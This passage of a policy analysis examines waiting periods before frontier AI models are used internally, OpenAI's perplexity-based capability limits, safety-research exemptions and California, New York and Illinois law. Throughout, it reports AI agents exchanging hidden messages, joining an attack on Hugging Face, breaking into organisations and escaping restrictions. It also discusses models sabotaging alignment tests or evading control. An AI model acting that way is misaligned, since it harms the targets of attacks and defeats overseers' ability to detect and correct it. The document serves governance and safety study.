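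The AI research thresholds did not halt any work because the frameworks do not require a halt at the levels the companies had reached, so neither company broke a promise about AI research by continuing. When GPT-6.2 Astra met OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement in November, the framework specifically required OpenAI to secure the model, and OpenAI released it. Anthropic's declaration the same month led to disclosure.

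This record can be read as good news about voluntary restraint, since the companies stopped valuable work several times when no rule required it. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic reassigned some of its senior technical leaders. Investors have not reacted badly to such steps so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy, according to Tech Trenches. Still, there was no sign that the six-week delay alarmed shareholders.

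A less favourable reading is that the companies stop only after something has gone wrong. This fits OpenAI's record well. Its agents were leaving messages for one another in May, but the company did not halt anything in response until it had connected them with the attack in July. Even the Astra pause came in the aftermath. Anthropic's autumn delay is the exception, since Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. But it followed a summer in which Anthropic learned that Claude had broken into three organisations, and it is easier to postpone a future training run than to take a working model away from researchers who rely on it.

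If incidents are what usually stops internal work, faster AI research is unlikely to stop it, because doubling the pace of research doesn't set off a monitor or lead another company to find an intruder in its servers. The closest either company came to citing speed was in August, when OpenAI said that rapid progress in its internal research had made its safety work more urgent. Without an incident, a company would have to choose to stop, and Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, takes nearly the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants companies to pause AI research itself as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many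 years. The halts of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI ended its September pause as soon as it judged its systems secure.

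## Would a waiting period before research use close the gap?

A waiting period would shorten the time a developer has to use an unreleased model to build the next one, and it would rule out the fastest kind of recursive self-improvement. The 14-day wait Anthropic chose for itself would slow research only slightly. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days, which would slow it more. OpenAI proposes limiting how capable models may become, which would not restrict research use of existing models.

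### Anthropic's 14-day rule

The rule Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 requires a 14-day wait before a new model that advances the frontier can be used to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt.

The waiting period starts when training ends, but that date can be hard to determine because developers often keep adjusting a model. If Anthropic finishes the main training on 1 March and keeps tuning the model until 20 March, the wait ends on either 15 March or 3 April, depending on which date counts. Anthropic has not said publicly whether staff may use an unfinished version for research in the meantime, though allowing it would defeat the purpose of the wait.

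Whether the waiting period would apply to a new model also depends on whether Anthropic, which decides which models count, measures the frontier by its own best model or by the best in the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports Google's claim that its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents. If the industry's best model sets the standard, a new Claude could be much better than the previous one but still trail Google's, and so avoid the wait.

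The rule may delay research by less than 14 days. Anthropic checks that a model is safe for internal use before its safety researchers get it, and it can run those checks during the wait. If the checks take ten days, the rule delays other researchers by only four days.

NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes the 14-day period as experimental. That fits Amodei's description of Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps, and The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic could also end the experiment without board approval or a published new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Changes to that policy require both, but the waiting period is not in it.

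The rule also came too late to restrict the three unreleased models METR found, because their training had ended by October. Anthropic will start pre-training its next model in January at the earliest. Unless the company finishes a model already in a later stage of training, the rule may not apply to any model for months.

### How a minimum wait limits the number of generations

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He fears a similar chain reaction in AI development, in which each new model helps build the next one faster.

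Suppose a company needs 60 days to build a model's successor. The successor doubles the speed of research, so the generation after that takes 30 days, the next takes 15, and so on. The total time is

$$60 + 30 + 15 + \dots = \frac{60}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 120 \text{ days}$$

Under these assumptions, infinitely many generations would fit into 120 days. No company could do this in practice, because training runs take time and chips are limited, but the calculation illustrates why people worry about a loop that speeds itself up.

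Now suppose each new model must wait *w* days before it can help with the next. However fast the research becomes, each generation takes at least *w* days, so the number in a year can't exceed

$$N = \frac{365}{w}$$

A waiting period would cap model generations at about 26 a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. A runaway within 120 days would become impossible. But 26 generations a year is far more than any company produces now, so the 14-day wait would matter only after AI research had sped up enormously. The longer waits could matter much sooner.

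The limit counts only generations in which each model helps to build the next. It doesn't cap how much each model improves on the last, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger improvements.

### What continues during the wait

The arithmetic also assumes that nobody works on the next model during the wait. In practice, researchers would keep working on it using the previous model, which also speeds up their work.

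In the same example, the first successor is ready on day 60. With no waiting period, the second would be ready on day 90. If all research stopped during a 14-day wait, it would be ready on day 104. If researchers instead kept using the old model until day 74 and then switched, it would be ready on day 97, a delay of seven days.

The rule becomes weaker still with later generations. The fifth successor takes seven and a half days to build with an older model, so the company finishes it before the fourth has completed its wait. The limit of 26 still applies to chains in which each model helps to build the next, but the company no longer needs such a chain. The table shows when the eighth successor would be ready.

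| Waiting period | Most generations a year, if each model helps to build the next | Eighth successor, if research stops during each wait | Eighth successor, if older models carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 14 days | 26 | Day 218 | Day 155 |
| 60 days | 6 | Day 540 | Day 225 |
| 90 days | 4 | Day 750 | Day 259 |

These dates show how much the delay depends on whether older models stay in use during the wait. If they do, a 14-day wait delays the eighth successor by about five weeks, and a 90-day wait delays it by four and a half months. The dates are not forecasts, since the eighth successor would make research 256 times as fast as at the start, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice its earlier pace.

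A waiting period of *w* days limits researchers to models that are at least *w* days old. If a company trains a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait keeps its researchers one model behind. Anthropic's three unreleased models came so close together that a 60-day wait would have kept its researchers one or two models behind for much of the autumn. A 14-day wait would have kept them behind for only two weeks after each model.

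At today's speeds, the 14-day wait would slow research only a little. If researchers work at 1.5 times normal speed with the old model and twice normal speed with the new one, as assumed earlier, they lose half a day of progress for each day of the wait, or seven days per model. They would lose 30 days with the 60-day wait and 45 with the 90-day wait.

Researchers can recover part of this loss by queueing work. During the wait, they can plan experiments, prepare data and have the old model write routine code. When the wait ends, thousands of copies of the new model can start on the backlog. The shortage of chips would limit how fast the researchers could catch up, since experiments need computing power no matter who designed them.

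The rule also doesn't stop the next training run. If Anthropic had already chosen a training method, it could train the successor during the current model's waiting period.

### The argument over 60 to 90 days

Amodei defends the 14-day wait by arguing that even a short delay helps. He also wants a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, set by law so that it would apply to Anthropic's American competitors too. A qualified agency could extend that period, and the law would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. The waiting period is one of five principles he wants in legislation.

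The stronger argument for the longer period is that people need time to study a new model. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack about eight weeks after it first saw their messages, and METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Both would have fitted into 90 days but not into 14.

A waiting period is useful only if the evaluators' results affect what happens next. A fixed 90-day wait ends on schedule even if the evaluators have found a serious fault, unless the agency extends it or another rule blocks the model. Under Anthropic's own rule, the company decides what to do on day 15.

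The wording of a law would also matter. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the 60 to 90 day wait as applying to a model much more capable than existing ones. A company might then avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades, none big enough to count.

Some critics think any waiting period misses the point. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a post by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities. A waiting period sets no such limit. A company that goes through four model generations a year instead of forty still reaches the same capability, only later.

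Amodei rejects a ban partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. The disagreement is largely about whether safety research can catch up during a delay. If it can, waiting 60 to 90 days per generation may help a great deal, but otherwise the wait only postpones the same dangers.

Opponents of any limit object to the people who would enforce it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. In Freedom Bunker's summary, he criticises Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the big companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

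His first objection applies more to powers to approve or block models than to a fixed waiting period, which leaves officials little discretion. The power to extend the wait restores some discretion. His second objection is weaker here because the wait applies only to companies at the frontier. A start-up behind them could use its own new models immediately, which would help it catch up.

Foreign competitors are a harder problem because an American law would not bind developers in China, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants to combine domestic rules with limits on chip exports to China. Whether those limits would make up for the lost research time depends on how well they work.

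For now, no other developer has to wait. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". On the assumptions above, a rival that uses its new models immediately would gain about a week on Anthropic with each model, a gap small enough that Anthropic can probably tolerate it.

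Amodei hopes that other companies will follow voluntarily. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

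His first essay gives this some support by calling for outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to having them, and the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September advocated similar steps. But evaluators take up much less of a company's research time than a 90-day wait would, and no other large developer was known to have adopted a waiting period by the start of December.

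Anthropic also said in its stock market filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic filed this before it announced the 14-day rule, so the statement doesn't contradict the rule, but it does show that investors had no reason to treat the company's calls for a slower pace as promises about its own work.

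### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, one based on how capable a model is. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

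$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

OpenAI measures the score on a fixed sample of its own internal code, and a lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

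Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability. When OpenAI moved to a model scoring about 0.76, or 47%, it began to get answers to open mathematics problems it had been setting for more than a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could set off a burst of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, describing the worry that clever ideas lower the score and models with lower scores are better at finding clever ideas.

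Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor models better. One such improvement would be a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, extended the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,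 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Such a limit would cover models kept for internal use, since Pachocki asks for "a first limit on development", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training and stop before the model crosses the limit, whereas Anthropic's rule starts only once the model exists. OpenAI's published scores already include a model it had not released.

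Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki also wants shared standards for attacking safety cases to find their flaws before a model's "first use". If "first use" includes use by the developer's own staff, these standards would add a check before internal deployment.

The limit would not restrict research use of models that had not crossed it, though. Suppose the industry set it at 0.70 and a company had just trained a model at 0.76. Its researchers could use the new model to work on pre-training methods the same day. The limit would matter only when they were ready to train a model that would cross it, and by then they might have everything they needed to go well past it as soon as the industry relaxed it.

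Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from later training and from models that reason step by step. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is one reason he wants other measurements too.

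Different companies' models are also hard to compare, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft managed a comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenization. It got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a regulator or a rival without access to OpenAI's code could not repeat the test. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, suggests measuring bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model divides text, and using new test data.

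OpenAI's proposal does not yet commit any company to a limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that Pachocki announced no agreement or rule in force. OpenAI argues that the limits must be shared, because a company that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had already reported in October that it would be hard to get every frontier developer to agree. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but wants the law, not an agreement among companies, to set the limits.

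## Should safety research be exempt from a pause?

A safety exemption makes sense for work that examines a new model, because researchers need to run a model to find its faults. It is harder to justify for work that uses the new model to do research, since that can speed up AI development even when the project is about safety. Most exemptions that companies and outsiders have proposed do not separate these two kinds of work.

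### The exemptions so far

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts alignment, security and safety research once the company judges the model safe to use internally. The law Amodei proposes would have a narrower exception, for safety and alignment testing, in which the model is what is being studied. An exemption for research could also cover thousands of copies of the model writing code and running experiments, as long as the topic is safety.

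annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on LessWrong, also limits the exemption to testing. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could not use that version internally "for purposes beyond safety testing" for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. There is one emergency exception. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could release that one version early, for that incident only.

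One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

The idea of continuing safety work during a pause predates these rules. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety protocols and make existing systems safer and easier to interpret. An exemption for safety research was hardly necessary, because the pause applied only to training more powerful models and researchers could have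 kept using GPT-4 for anything.

Later proposals would have a leading company use its lead to work on safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes a scenario in which the leading company is willing to use up much of its lead to deal with misalignment. A company six months ahead could stop improving its models for up to six months and put its staff and chips to work on safety. The purpose of such a pause is safety research, so it would make little sense without an exemption for that research.

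### The case for an exemption

Safety researchers need the newest model because findings about an older one may not hold for it. OpenAI's December post on measuring alignment notes that a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so researchers have to keep rebuilding their tests. The post also reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is testing it. Researchers could not have discovered this difference without seeing the models in both settings.

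Safety researchers also need early access to models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. If a pause kept safety researchers away from unfinished models, they would miss problems of this kind.

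The other argument for an exemption is that a pause is meant to give safety work time to catch up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and better operations. If safety research stopped too, models would be no better understood at the end of the pause than at the start. Lawmakers and the public would still have gained some time to prepare, but that is a much smaller benefit.

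The time gained may also be short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. In this model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days, or about four months. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström estimated more simply that Anthropic's rule would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days if six more generations of Claude lead to the point of no return and nothing happens during each wait.

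With so little time, the speed of safety research matters. If researchers lose seven days of progress per model to a 14-day wait, as in the earlier example, an exemption would save six weeks of safety progress over Häggström's six generations. That is a real gain, but it assumes that the new model speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else.

AI can already do some safety research. Amodei writes in his November essay that the systems that bring the risks, "pointed in the right direction", are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. OpenAI uses agents to provoke misbehaviour in its models. It apparently also kept using some of its strongest models to attack its isolated environments during the September pause, which would be a safety exemption in practice.

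In August 2026, Anthropic studied AI agents that do alignment research, which it calls automated alignment researchers. The study covered ten target failures and included 28 human researchers, and Anthropic attached a caveat to comparing the people with the agents. Such comparisons are generally difficult because agents and people differ in working time, computing power and prior knowledge. A fixed list of failures also doesn't test the ability to notice a failure that nobody has listed, which is a hard part of safety research. The study is therefore better evidence for letting agents work on known problems than for handing them a whole safety programme.

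The exemption may become more valuable as models improve. According to the AI Futures Project, slowing down is more useful late, when models are very capable, than early, partly because those models can help with alignment. But an unsafe model could also do the most damage at that stage.

### The case against

Safety methods often make models more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rank highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to make GPT-3 follow instructions better and produce fewer false or toxic answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

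In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues presented their method of training language models with human feedback as alignment research. Human raters preferred the output of a model trained this way to that of a model more than a hundred times larger without the training. Later that year, OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT. A pause with a safety exemption in 2022 would therefore probably have allowed one of the main steps towards ChatGPT, which set off the current AI race.

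Companies can also stretch the "safety research" label without meaning to deceive anyone. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows far more about its research than the regulator and most research will probably mix the two. For example, after OpenAI's long-running model broke its restrictions, the company trained it to remember its instructions better. Remembering instructions through a long task makes a model safer and also a better research assistant.

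Pressure to classify other research as safety research would grow with the length of the pause. During a 90-day pause, a company would have a model that could speed up its most valuable work, but could use it only for safety research. Every team would then have a reason to look for a safety benefit in its own project, and most could find one.

The most serious objection is that exempt research would use a possibly unsafe model at scale. Transformer notes that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's protections. An employee with bad intentions could use one to plan a large cyberattack. A misaligned model could also sabotage the research on its own.

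Safety research is the worst place for a model to sabotage its work, because the sabotage is harder to notice. If a model writes bad code for a faster chip, someone will probably notice that the chip is slow. But if it makes an alignment test slightly too easy, the next model passes and nobody has a reason to check again. The AI Futures Project says one advantage of its nine-month rule is that AI systems would take longer to become able to sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. An exemption that lets the newest model do alignment research gives up part of that advantage.

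Anthropic's condition that a model must first be safe for internal use is only a partial answer, because the company judges safety using tests that the exempt research is partly meant to improve. The attack on Hugging Face also began during an evaluation, which almost any safety exemption would have allowed.

### Five projects under three rules

The drafting problem is easier to see with particular projects. Suppose a company's staff have been using Model A, and the company has just finished training Model B. During the waiting period, staff may use Model B for research only if the project is exempt. Five teams apply:

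- **Interpretability.** The interpretability team wants to examine Model B's internal activity to learn whether it recognises tests.
- **Human feedback.** The team that turns raw models into products wants Model B to help design a better way of learning from people's rankings, so that later models follow their users' intentions more closely.
- **Monitoring classifiers.** The security team wants Model B to write thousands of examples of agents misbehaving, on which it will train a small model to flag such behaviour.
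- **Automated red-teaming.** The reinforcement learning team wants copies of Model B to attack the environments in which the company trains its models, to find ways out.
- **Training code.** The alignment team wants Model B to rewrite its training code so that an alignment experiment finishes sooner.

An exemption could depend on the purpose of the project, on which team does it, or on what it produces.

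| Project | By purpose | By team | By what is produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Human feedback | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Monitoring classifiers | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Automated red-teaming | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Training code | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |

Exempting research by its purpose would exclude none of the five teams, since all of them can honestly claim a safety purpose. The exemption could also speed up training unrelated to safety. Suppose the alignment experiment uses 1% of the company's computing power, the company's other training runs use 50%, and the new training code cuts the computing power needed for training by a fifth. The code would save 0.2% of the company's computing power on the experiment and another 10% if the company used it for the other runs. A stricter rule could require safety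 to be the only purpose, but that would exclude the human feedback project and give every team a reason to describe its aims more narrowly.

Exempting work by team is the easiest rule to apply, since anyone can look up who works where, but it gives poor results. It exempts the training code because an alignment team asked for it, and it blocks the red-teaming because the people who know the environments best work outside the safety teams. The company can also change what is exempt by moving staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began moving more than 100 technical employees into safety and security work. That was probably good for safety, but under this rule, any old project a researcher brought along would become exempt.

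**A rule based on what a project produces** does best on the list, because it blocks the two projects whose results would go straight into training a more capable model. One failure is that it may block research that alignment badly needs. If the new feedback method makes models follow people's intentions, the company has a safety reason to want it as soon as possible.

The rule also requires someone to predict how the company will use a result that doesn't exist yet. A classifier that recognises bad behaviour can score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and better scoring can produce a more capable model. The attacks that Model B invents can become training tasks that make Model C better at hacking. Even the interpretability team might discover why the model fails at a certain kind of reasoning. The company could promise not to use any exempt result in capability research until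 the waiting period ends, but with a 14-day wait, that only delays the benefit by two weeks.

The drafter may do better to ask whether the project needs Model B or whether Model A would do. The interpretability team needs Model B because it is studying that model. The security team needs it for at least some examples, because the classifier has to catch Model B's kinds of misbehaviour. The red team needs it too, because the environments have to contain Model B and its successors. But Model A can write the training code and help with most of the human feedback project. Gould and Bostock find that waiting periods cause little delay because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. For the same reason, safety researchers lose little by using the older model for ordinary coding.

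For these five projects, asking whether the work needs Model B leads to the same answers as the rule about results, and a company can answer that question before the work starts. But this test doesn't make the exempt work less dangerous. The red-teaming project has the clearest need for Model B and is also the riskiest of the five, because it involves telling a new and very capable model to break out of its environment.

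### Caps, publication and outside approval

Since no rule sorts every project correctly, it helps to limit how much damage a wrong answer can do. One way is to cap the computing power for exempt work. The AI Futures Project's model shows how much the size of the allowance matters. In its scenario, companies use 70% of their computing power to serve customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for research on capabilities. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. If *c* is the share for capabilities, *s* the share for safety and *σ* the fraction of safety work that in effect advances capabilities, the total share that advances capabilities is

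$$C = c + \sigma s = 5\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 10\%$$

Even ordinary spillover doubles the capability effort. If companies stretched the definition of safety work until half of it advanced capabilities, *C* would rise to 17.5%. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, which would again make *C* 10%. It would raise the share towards 25% only if the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much progress in capabilities.

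These shares are minimums, because the group wants companies to do more safety research than they would choose to. OpenAI's history suggests that a company's own promise may not be enough. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that computing power. During a pause, the share would also have to be a maximum, so that exempt work could not grow to fill the company's idle chips.

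A small share of a large company's computing power can run a great many agents, so a cap on chips does not limit how many copies of an unsafe model are at work. A pledge could instead cap the number of agents. Anthropic's main internal platform had roughly 30,000 agents, so a 5% limit would have allowed 1,500 to run on a new model for exempt work. People could not read everything 1,500 agents do, but a company could monitor them much more closely than 30,000.

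Another limit, proposed by the AI Futures Project, would require companies to publish the code and results of their exempt research, with some exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A company that used the allowance to improve its own models would spend its own resources and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. Regulators would only have to check that the work was public, not decide whether it was about safety. However, a company may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which makes the safety research less relevant to its real models. Publication also spreads any capability gains from the research. If the company published the faster training code from the example, rivals outside the pause could use it the same day.

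The third limit is approval by someone outside the company. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's November essay allows for an evaluator to judge where safety work ends, though under Anthropic's own rule the company still decides. An outside judge would have less reason to count other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could also estimate how much a company would gain from using its safety research results in its own models, and adjust the allowance accordingly.

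This would work only if the judge understood the research and could refuse. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who cannot see the training code would not know that making it faster would help every other run.

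Agents can start thousands of jobs a day, so an outside reviewer could approve kinds of project but not each job. The riskiest kind, such as telling a new model to break out of its environment, requires only a few exercises per model, so the reviewer could separately approve the isolation and monitoring for each one.

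## Which laws reach internal use?

California, New York and Illinois have laws that explicitly cover a developer's internal use of frontier models, but at the start of December 2026 only California's had taken effect. All three require the largest developers to write down how they handle the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries. None lets the state stop that use. It is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act applies to a model that only its maker uses. Most U.S. federal proposals concern the release of models.

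### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Neither condition depends on release, so the law covers a model that only the developer's staff have used.

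AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Staff use is therefore not deployment, and the law deals with it separately. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, two of which concern internal use. One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The other is "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

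SB 53's duty to manage risk from internal use has no qualifier like "extensively", so it also covers use by a research team of fifty. But the company only has to describe its approach and follow it. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a company to finish an assessment before staff get access.

The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

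Faster AI research is not on this list, though it could be covered indirectly, because the model that causes the incident doesn't have to be the one the company uses. If a company could foresee that using Model A for research would lead to a Model B that escapes control, its use of Model A could count as a catastrophic risk, but the company makes that assessment itself.

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential. Late amendments to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. If staff use a model from day 1 and the company releases it on day 90, as in the earlier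 example, the state might first read about the internal use around the time of release.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it involved this kind of deception.

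### Does publishing a framework make its promises enforceable?

The law makes a large developer's own framework enforceable to a limited extent. If the developer fails to comply with it, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies when a developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a false statement about its risks.

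If a company's framework promises that staff will not use a new model for research until a safety review is complete, and the company skips the review, California could fine it under SB 53. The law does not make clear whether this would be one violation or one for every day of use. It also does not provide for ordering the company to stop using the model, so the company could pay the fine and keep using it.

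Gallagher argues that a maximum fine of $1 million does little to deter companies of this size. When she wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53 makes a promise enforceable only if it is in the framework a company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, but its most detailed promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could make its 14-day waiting period enforceable in California by adding the period to the compliance framework. OpenAI's position is less clear. It calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of the governance framework it published in May, so one could argue that the Preparedness Framework's promises are enforceable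 too.

The rule against false statements reaches further, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that its researchers had stopped using a model when they had not, it could be breaking the law even if the pause was voluntary. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a sincere promise does not become false just because the company later drops it.

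A company can also rewrite its framework without the state's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Until June 2026, for example, California could have fined xAI for breaking its promise to review certain risks before extensive internal use. xAI has since dropped that promise, and the state could not force the company to restore it. The state could still argue that the general rule left in the framework does not adequately describe how xAI reviews such use, which every framework must cover.

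Gallagher concludes that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. She would prefer standards from an independent body, like the nonprofit board that writes American accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Dean Ball of OpenAI has argued that prescribing so little may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good standards. Gallagher thinks he is probably right about lawmakers, but she objects to companies setting the standards instead.

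### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 largely copy California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

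| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
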